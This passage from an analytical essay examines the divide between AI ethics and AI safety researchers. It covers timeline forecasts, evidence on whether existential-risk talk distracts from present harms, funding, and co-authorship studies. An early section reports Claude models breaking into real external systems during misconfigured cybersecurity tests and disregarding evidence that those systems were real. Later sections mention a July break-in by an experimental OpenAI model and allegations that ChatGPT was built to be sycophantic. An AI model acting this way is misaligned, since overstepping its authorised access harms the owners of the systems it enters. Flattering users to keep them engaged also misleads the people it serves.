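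### Three cases on four dimensions

Some recent incidents belong in the lower right of the plot, diagonally opposite gradual collapse, because they involve advanced systems with immediate effects. Anthropic (2026) analysed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish a task.

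The incidents were much milder than the takeover Häggström describes. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. Still, the long-term camp's central worry is an AI system that does harm in pursuit of a goal, and these were documented cases of that, with victims Anthropic could notify. The problem also meets both of Brundage's definitions, since society is grappling with it today and it arose because AI is much more advanced than it was in 2017.

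The table rates these incidents alongside the COMPAS risk score and Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased risk score | Existing, fairly simple software | Immediate for defendants, possibly lasting for inequality | High, from court and arrest records | Severe for individuals, far short of extinction |
| Gradual collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Current systems and moderately better ones | Begin now, build over years, end in permanent loss | Mixed: many of the separate harms are documented, the collapse is conjecture | As large as possible |
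| Break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | Among the most advanced of 2026 | Immediate | High that they happened, lower on why | Limited so far |

Only the risk score fits its usual label neatly. Gradual collapse combines the near-term camp's subject matter with the long-term camp's stakes. The break-ins involve the long-term camp's subject matter, but the evidence is the kind the near-term camp has always asked for.

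### Moral and factual disagreements

Two people could agree on every cell of that table and still disagree about which case deserves more work. Prunkl and Whittlestone trace such disputes to differing moral and factual beliefs.

One moral question is whether people have a special duty to those alive now over future generations. Another is whether the worst-off should come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect someone who puts the worst-off first to work on global fairness or social justice, regardless of how that person weighs the certainty of AI's impacts against their extremity.

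That is likely but not inevitable. The same person might count future people equally and fear that AI could entrench a brutal dictatorship for centuries. Its victims might be as badly off as anyone alive today, and far more numerous, so concern for the worst-off could put that person in the long-term camp.

The factual questions include how severe each harm is, how fast AI will advance, and whether anyone can usefully influence distant events. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars partly concerned the last question, since he asked how anyone could work productively on such a remote problem. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind speakers' opinions on AI risk, argued similarly that if the danger is centuries away, action now is unlikely to change the outcome and later generations will be better placed to deal with it.

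People often conflate the two sorts of belief. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts about the arguments for AI catastrophe also weaken the practical case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. But those doubts are factual. A person can care a great deal about future generations and think AI is unlikely to harm them, or care only about people alive today and, like Price, find the danger to them alarming.

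*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* raises the possibility that AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree less about values than they seem to, and that some of the tension between them comes from the different methods and standards of evidence they inherited from their disciplines.

### How fast AI is advancing

Speed is the factual question on which evidence has changed most since 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens,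 the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

Counted from 2026, Etzioni's 25-year cutoff reaches 2051, so the median expert's date now falls just inside his foreseeable horizon. He asked about superintelligence, however, which is a higher bar.

These forecasts may still be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI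 researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

AI has moved faster than most forecasters expected, but some overestimated its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked progress against *AI 2027*, one of the boldest scenarios, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. They first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, then raised the figure to about 75 percent in July.

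None of this refutes a median of 2050. Excelling at mathematics and coding is a long way from outperforming strong professionals in every office job, and Todd acknowledges that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. But forecasters who expected results that anyone can check to come later than they did may be making the same mistake here. At the very least, a plan that assumes AI is centuries from being dangerous now contradicts the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters.

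Faster progress doesn't show that early work helps, because it also leaves less time for it. The test incidents are some evidence on whether early work helps. Anthropic recreated the most serious one as a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often. It could not identify a single root cause, and it warned that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. Researchers in 2016 had no such incident to study, so Ng's objection was stronger then than it is now.

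### Limits of the scheme

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate when an issue arises from how long its consequences last in their list of what the old labels confuse, but one of their four dimensions, "impacts", merges the two. A harm that began in 2016 and never ends could share a place on the plot with one that will begin in 2050 and pass quickly, even though the first calls for a remedy now and the second for forecasting and preparation. This is why the impacts column in the table above needed extra words.

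"Certainty" also covers both how probable an effect is and how well people understand it. Scientists understand asteroid impacts well, though a large one is very unlikely in any given century.

Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the dimensions are not independent. Studying the largest effects usually requires more speculation, and they suspect that this tension is a central cause of the divide. If most issues did line up from small and certain to vast and speculative, we would lose little by keeping the old labels. Gradual collapse and the test incidents are counterexamples, and one of those happened only in 2026.

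Clearer terms can't settle conflicts of value. Loi and colleagues object to trading rights violations against a small chance of extinction, and they would still object if a longtermist specified the capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity involved. Greater clarity might even intensify the dispute, because vague words sometimes let people work together without noticing how much they disagree. Stix and Maas's agreements leave the partners' reasons unresolved, so they depend on the partners not pressing such points.

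Prunkl and Whittlestone nevertheless want researchers to pursue these questions, and they make three recommendations. Researchers should specify what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", especially whether they mean capabilities or impacts. They should also state the assumptions behind their priorities. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, for example, states its focus on extreme risks, though Prunkl and Whittlestone think it could explain the reasons more fully. Finally, researchers should try to understand why others choose different problems, and conferences and journals could host these debates. Six years later, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* still leaves open which institutions would bring the two communities together, and suggests joint doctoral programmes and shared standards for peer review.

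## Evidence on distraction and on how separate the researchers are

Two factual claims recur in the dispute between the camps. The first is that attention to existential risk from AI distracts from AI's current harms, and the second is that AI ethics and AI safety researchers barely work together. People repeated both for years before anyone tested them. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Erich Grunewald (2023) complained that writers confidently asserted or denied the distraction claim without looking at any data.

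### Which premise needs evidence

The distraction argument assumes that attention is limited, that existential risk attracts some of it, and that present harms lose some as a result. Few people would dispute the first two premises, given how much coverage the open letters of 2023 received. The third doesn't follow from them. A newspaper that adds a story about AI takeover might drop one about biased policing software, but it might equally drop one about house prices, or find that readers now want more stories about AI of every kind.

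Grunewald found one article that explained how the distraction would happen, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. It argues that people have limited attention and copy one another in choosing what to focus on. But it warns that work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics would lose attention, and doesn't make that claim about work on AI's present harms.

Other critics are more specific about what they think is diverted from present harms. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that companies' talk of existential risk misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, said that such talk diverts both resources and legislative attention. Claims of distraction therefore need separate evidence for public concern, laws and money.

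Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), including Carina Prunkl, who helped devise the four dimensions, assess the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

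The causal step is the weakest part of the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about long-term risk. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

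Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing. Their verdict on the critics' case is fair, but a lack of evidence for distraction is not evidence that it doesn't happen. They rely on Grunewald for the stronger claim that concern about existential risk can increase attention to other harms. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

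### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

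One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

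The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
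| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

As intended, the headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. They mostly did not reduce concern about immediate harm, and in Study 1 they increased it. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one per category, found no such fall, so the Study 2 result may well be due to chance. Still, the article's title is more definite than its findings, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as no consistent evidence of distraction.

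In Study 3, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm as about equal.

These ratings can't measure what people do when they have to choose, because participants can rate both dangers highly. Reading five headlines is also very different from following months of news coverage. The people who decide which bills get hearings or which charities get grants face deadlines and budgets that survey participants do not.

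### Searches, followers and grants after 2023

Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the existential-risk side, looked at evidence from outside the laboratory. He examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a parallel with environmentalism, and considered each weak on its own.

The evidence from policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald counts this as some evidence that attention to existential risk crowds out other concerns, but adds that an international summit has good reason to choose dangers that are necessarily global.

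For searches, he used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3. The fall means little because copyright covers far more than AI. He also found a small negative effect on searches for "AI ethics", about 0.1, but doesn't mention it in his summary. He acknowledges that the model leaves out other likely causes.

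Well-known AI ethics advocates, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of coverage. But journalists often sought them out as critics of the extinction story, so new followers who came for Bender's rebuttals are not necessarily paying attention to biased software.

The grants are more persuasive because they involve real money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grunewald notes that grants take months to arrange, so a change of mood might not have affected them yet. Ford was also already committed to this work, and the funders most likely to be distracted are those new to AI and still deciding what to support.

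The comparison with environmentalism is inconclusive. People rarely call climate change a distraction from habitat loss, but Grunewald suspects this is because few environmentalists care only about the nearer problem. He ends by doubting that the distraction debate matters much, because he thinks people would stop arguing about which risk distracts from the other if they agreed on how large the risks were. He is mostly right, although moral disagreements about future generations would remain.

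### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

Three years later, both concerns remain part of politics. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers and social media. Bernard and Hendrix also count five complaints from private plaintiffs. According to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

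Meanwhile, members of Congress have put forward three bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.
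- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of them would override stronger state laws, so a state that wants tougher rules for chatbots could still pass them.

Discussion of existential risk could be crowding out present harms even though both get attention. Suppose Congress would have passed two laws protecting children from chatbots if nobody had raised the subject of extinction, and instead passes one. Both subjects would be on the agenda, but there would be one fewer law addressing present harms. Interest in AI as a whole has grown so much that present harms could get more attention every year and still get less than they otherwise would have. A proper test would compare legislatures that took up existential risk early with similar ones that did not.

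The state suits are particularly weak evidence here, because attorneys general and members of Congress have separate staffs and calendars. State lawyers were also suing technology companies over harm to children before the extinction debate reached them. Competition is more likely within a single institution, and there are signs of it in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The same week, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a joint letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave a present harm lower priority. They called binding standards for advanced AI the minimum and listed extra safety rules for children's chatbots among other measures that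 "deserve Congress's attention".

State officials, however, don't always separate near-term from long-term concerns. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states' demands range from deleting user data to restrictions on testing advanced models. Fifteen states have also demanded answers about the July break-in by an experimental OpenAI model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In these cases the same group of lawyers is working on both kinds of concern, so long-term risks may draw less attention away from near-term harms than they would if attention to one always came at the expense of the other.

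### Funding for both fields

*Closing the Gap*, by the newsletter writer bradleclerc, gives rough recent figures for both fields. It estimates that AI safety received $110 million to $130 million in outside funding in 2024. About 60 percent came from Coefficient Giving, which was on course to spend more than $130 million in 2025. In October 2025, ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security.

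bradleclerc describes this as about four times Coefficient Giving's annual spending on AI safety, but the $500 million is spread over five years. That is $100 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone was on course to spend in 2025, and not all of it will go to AI ethics research. The figures also leave out what companies spend on their own staff.

AI safety and AI ethics mostly have different donors. Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, while Humanity AI draws on older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. There is little reason to think Moskovitz would otherwise have paid for audits of welfare software, so money given to AI safety is probably not taken from AI ethics. The distraction argument is therefore less convincing for philanthropy than for Congress.

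Separate donors may help keep researchers apart, though. bradleclerc imagines someone who studies racial bias with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Such a researcher "basically doesn't exist", bradleclerc argues, because one set of funders would find the project too concerned with justice and the other would find it too technical.

### Who writes papers with whom

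Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how separate safety and ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety and those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, while 9.5 percent were mixed. They classified authors in the same way and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

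Their best-known result is that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links join members of the same group, a measure called homophily. If safety and ethics specialists chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent. Oddly, the overall figure is higher than the figure for either group, which is 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics.

The overall percentage is higher than either group's because a link between the groups counts against both of them but appears only once in the overall total. Suppose there are 100 such links. Safety then needs about 277 internal links to reach 73.5 percent (277 of 377), and ethics needs about 214 to reach its own figure. Overall, 491 of 591 links are internal, or 83.1 percent. The group figures are the better guide to a researcher's experience. More than a quarter of safety specialists' links, and nearly a third of ethics specialists',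 are with the other group.

This exact match also suggests that the calculation either leaves out mixed authors or assigns each of them to one side. This matters because 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers are mixed, so the kind of researcher bradleclerc thinks doesn't exist may be fairly common. However, the label is broad. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a paper on fairness could count as mixed just for using an ordinary technical word.

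Roytburg and Miller also measured how easily one author can reach another through a chain of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random among the same authors. The divide is therefore real, but the gap is not large. Part of the apparent divide comes from AI ethics itself being loosely connected. Only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics are connected within five steps, so an ethics specialist is slightly more likely to be within reach of a safety specialist than of another ethics specialist.

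The study's warning that the links between the groups depend dangerously on a few people is less convincing. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the groups, but the figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

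bradleclerc writes that without these authors the connection between the fields drops to zero. What drops to zero, after the removal of 100 authors, is the share of paths that run through the top 1 percent, and it does the same with shuffled labels. The top 5 percent still carry 81.8 percent of the paths, so the fields remain connected.

### How papers treat the other field

Researchers can also take an interest in another field without co-writing papers with its members. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, examines this in 3,555 papers. The ethics papers come from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so the safety papers come from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

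An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it integrates the two fields' concerns. The scores define four modes of engagement:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 papers |

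The 95.4 percent is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, while their scores can't distinguish refusal from having another subject. For example, runaway AI isn't particularly relevant to a paper on a faster way to detect bias in loan decisions.

Confrontation is rare in both fields, at 1.48 percent of ethics papers and 0.34 percent of safety papers. The difference is consistent with Häggström's impression that calls for the other camp to be quiet came mostly from AI ethics. But the percentages represent only about 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, and researchers don't usually attack each other in journal and conference papers. Safety papers more often fall into the coexistence and bridging modes, and 40 percent of them mention AI ethics at least once, while 25 percent of ethics papers mention AI safety.

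The two fields share more problems than these figures suggest. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how to prevent malicious use, and how a system can learn people's values. They overlap most directly on the last of these. About 31 percent of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of disengaged ones. A bridging paper might, for example, use a safety technique for training a model on human preferences to study whose preferences the model should follow.

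None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), while about 20 percent of disengaged papers do. This seems to be evidence against Baum's view that technical work was the simplest thing for the camps to share. But a method that keeps a medical system reliable could serve both camps even if its inventors never mentioned the divide, and this study would count their paper as disengaged.

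Harms can still go unnoticed when nobody examines the two sets of concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased those models against marginalised groups. A researcher who checked only for toxicity would have judged those methods successful.

The classification is shaky. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the AI model's scores on 272 papers with their own, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. They first got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores if they found the explanations justified, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check. They also examined only 100 of the nearly 3,400 papers that the model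 had classified as disengaged. If 2 percent of all the papers classified as disengaged were in the wrong category, the three rare modes, which now total 163 papers, would gain about 67.

Neither study sorts papers by time horizon. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "jailbreaking", which means tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. People do this to existing chatbots every day, so a paper about it would normally count as near-term. Their ethics keywords include job automation and "power asymmetry", whose effects could last for generations. Two people who both study present-day chatbots could appear on opposite sides of the divide, and two safety researchers would appear on the same side even if they disagreed completely about extinction. Measuring how often the near-term and long-term camps work together would require rating each paper on something like Prunkl and Whittlestone's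 four dimensions.
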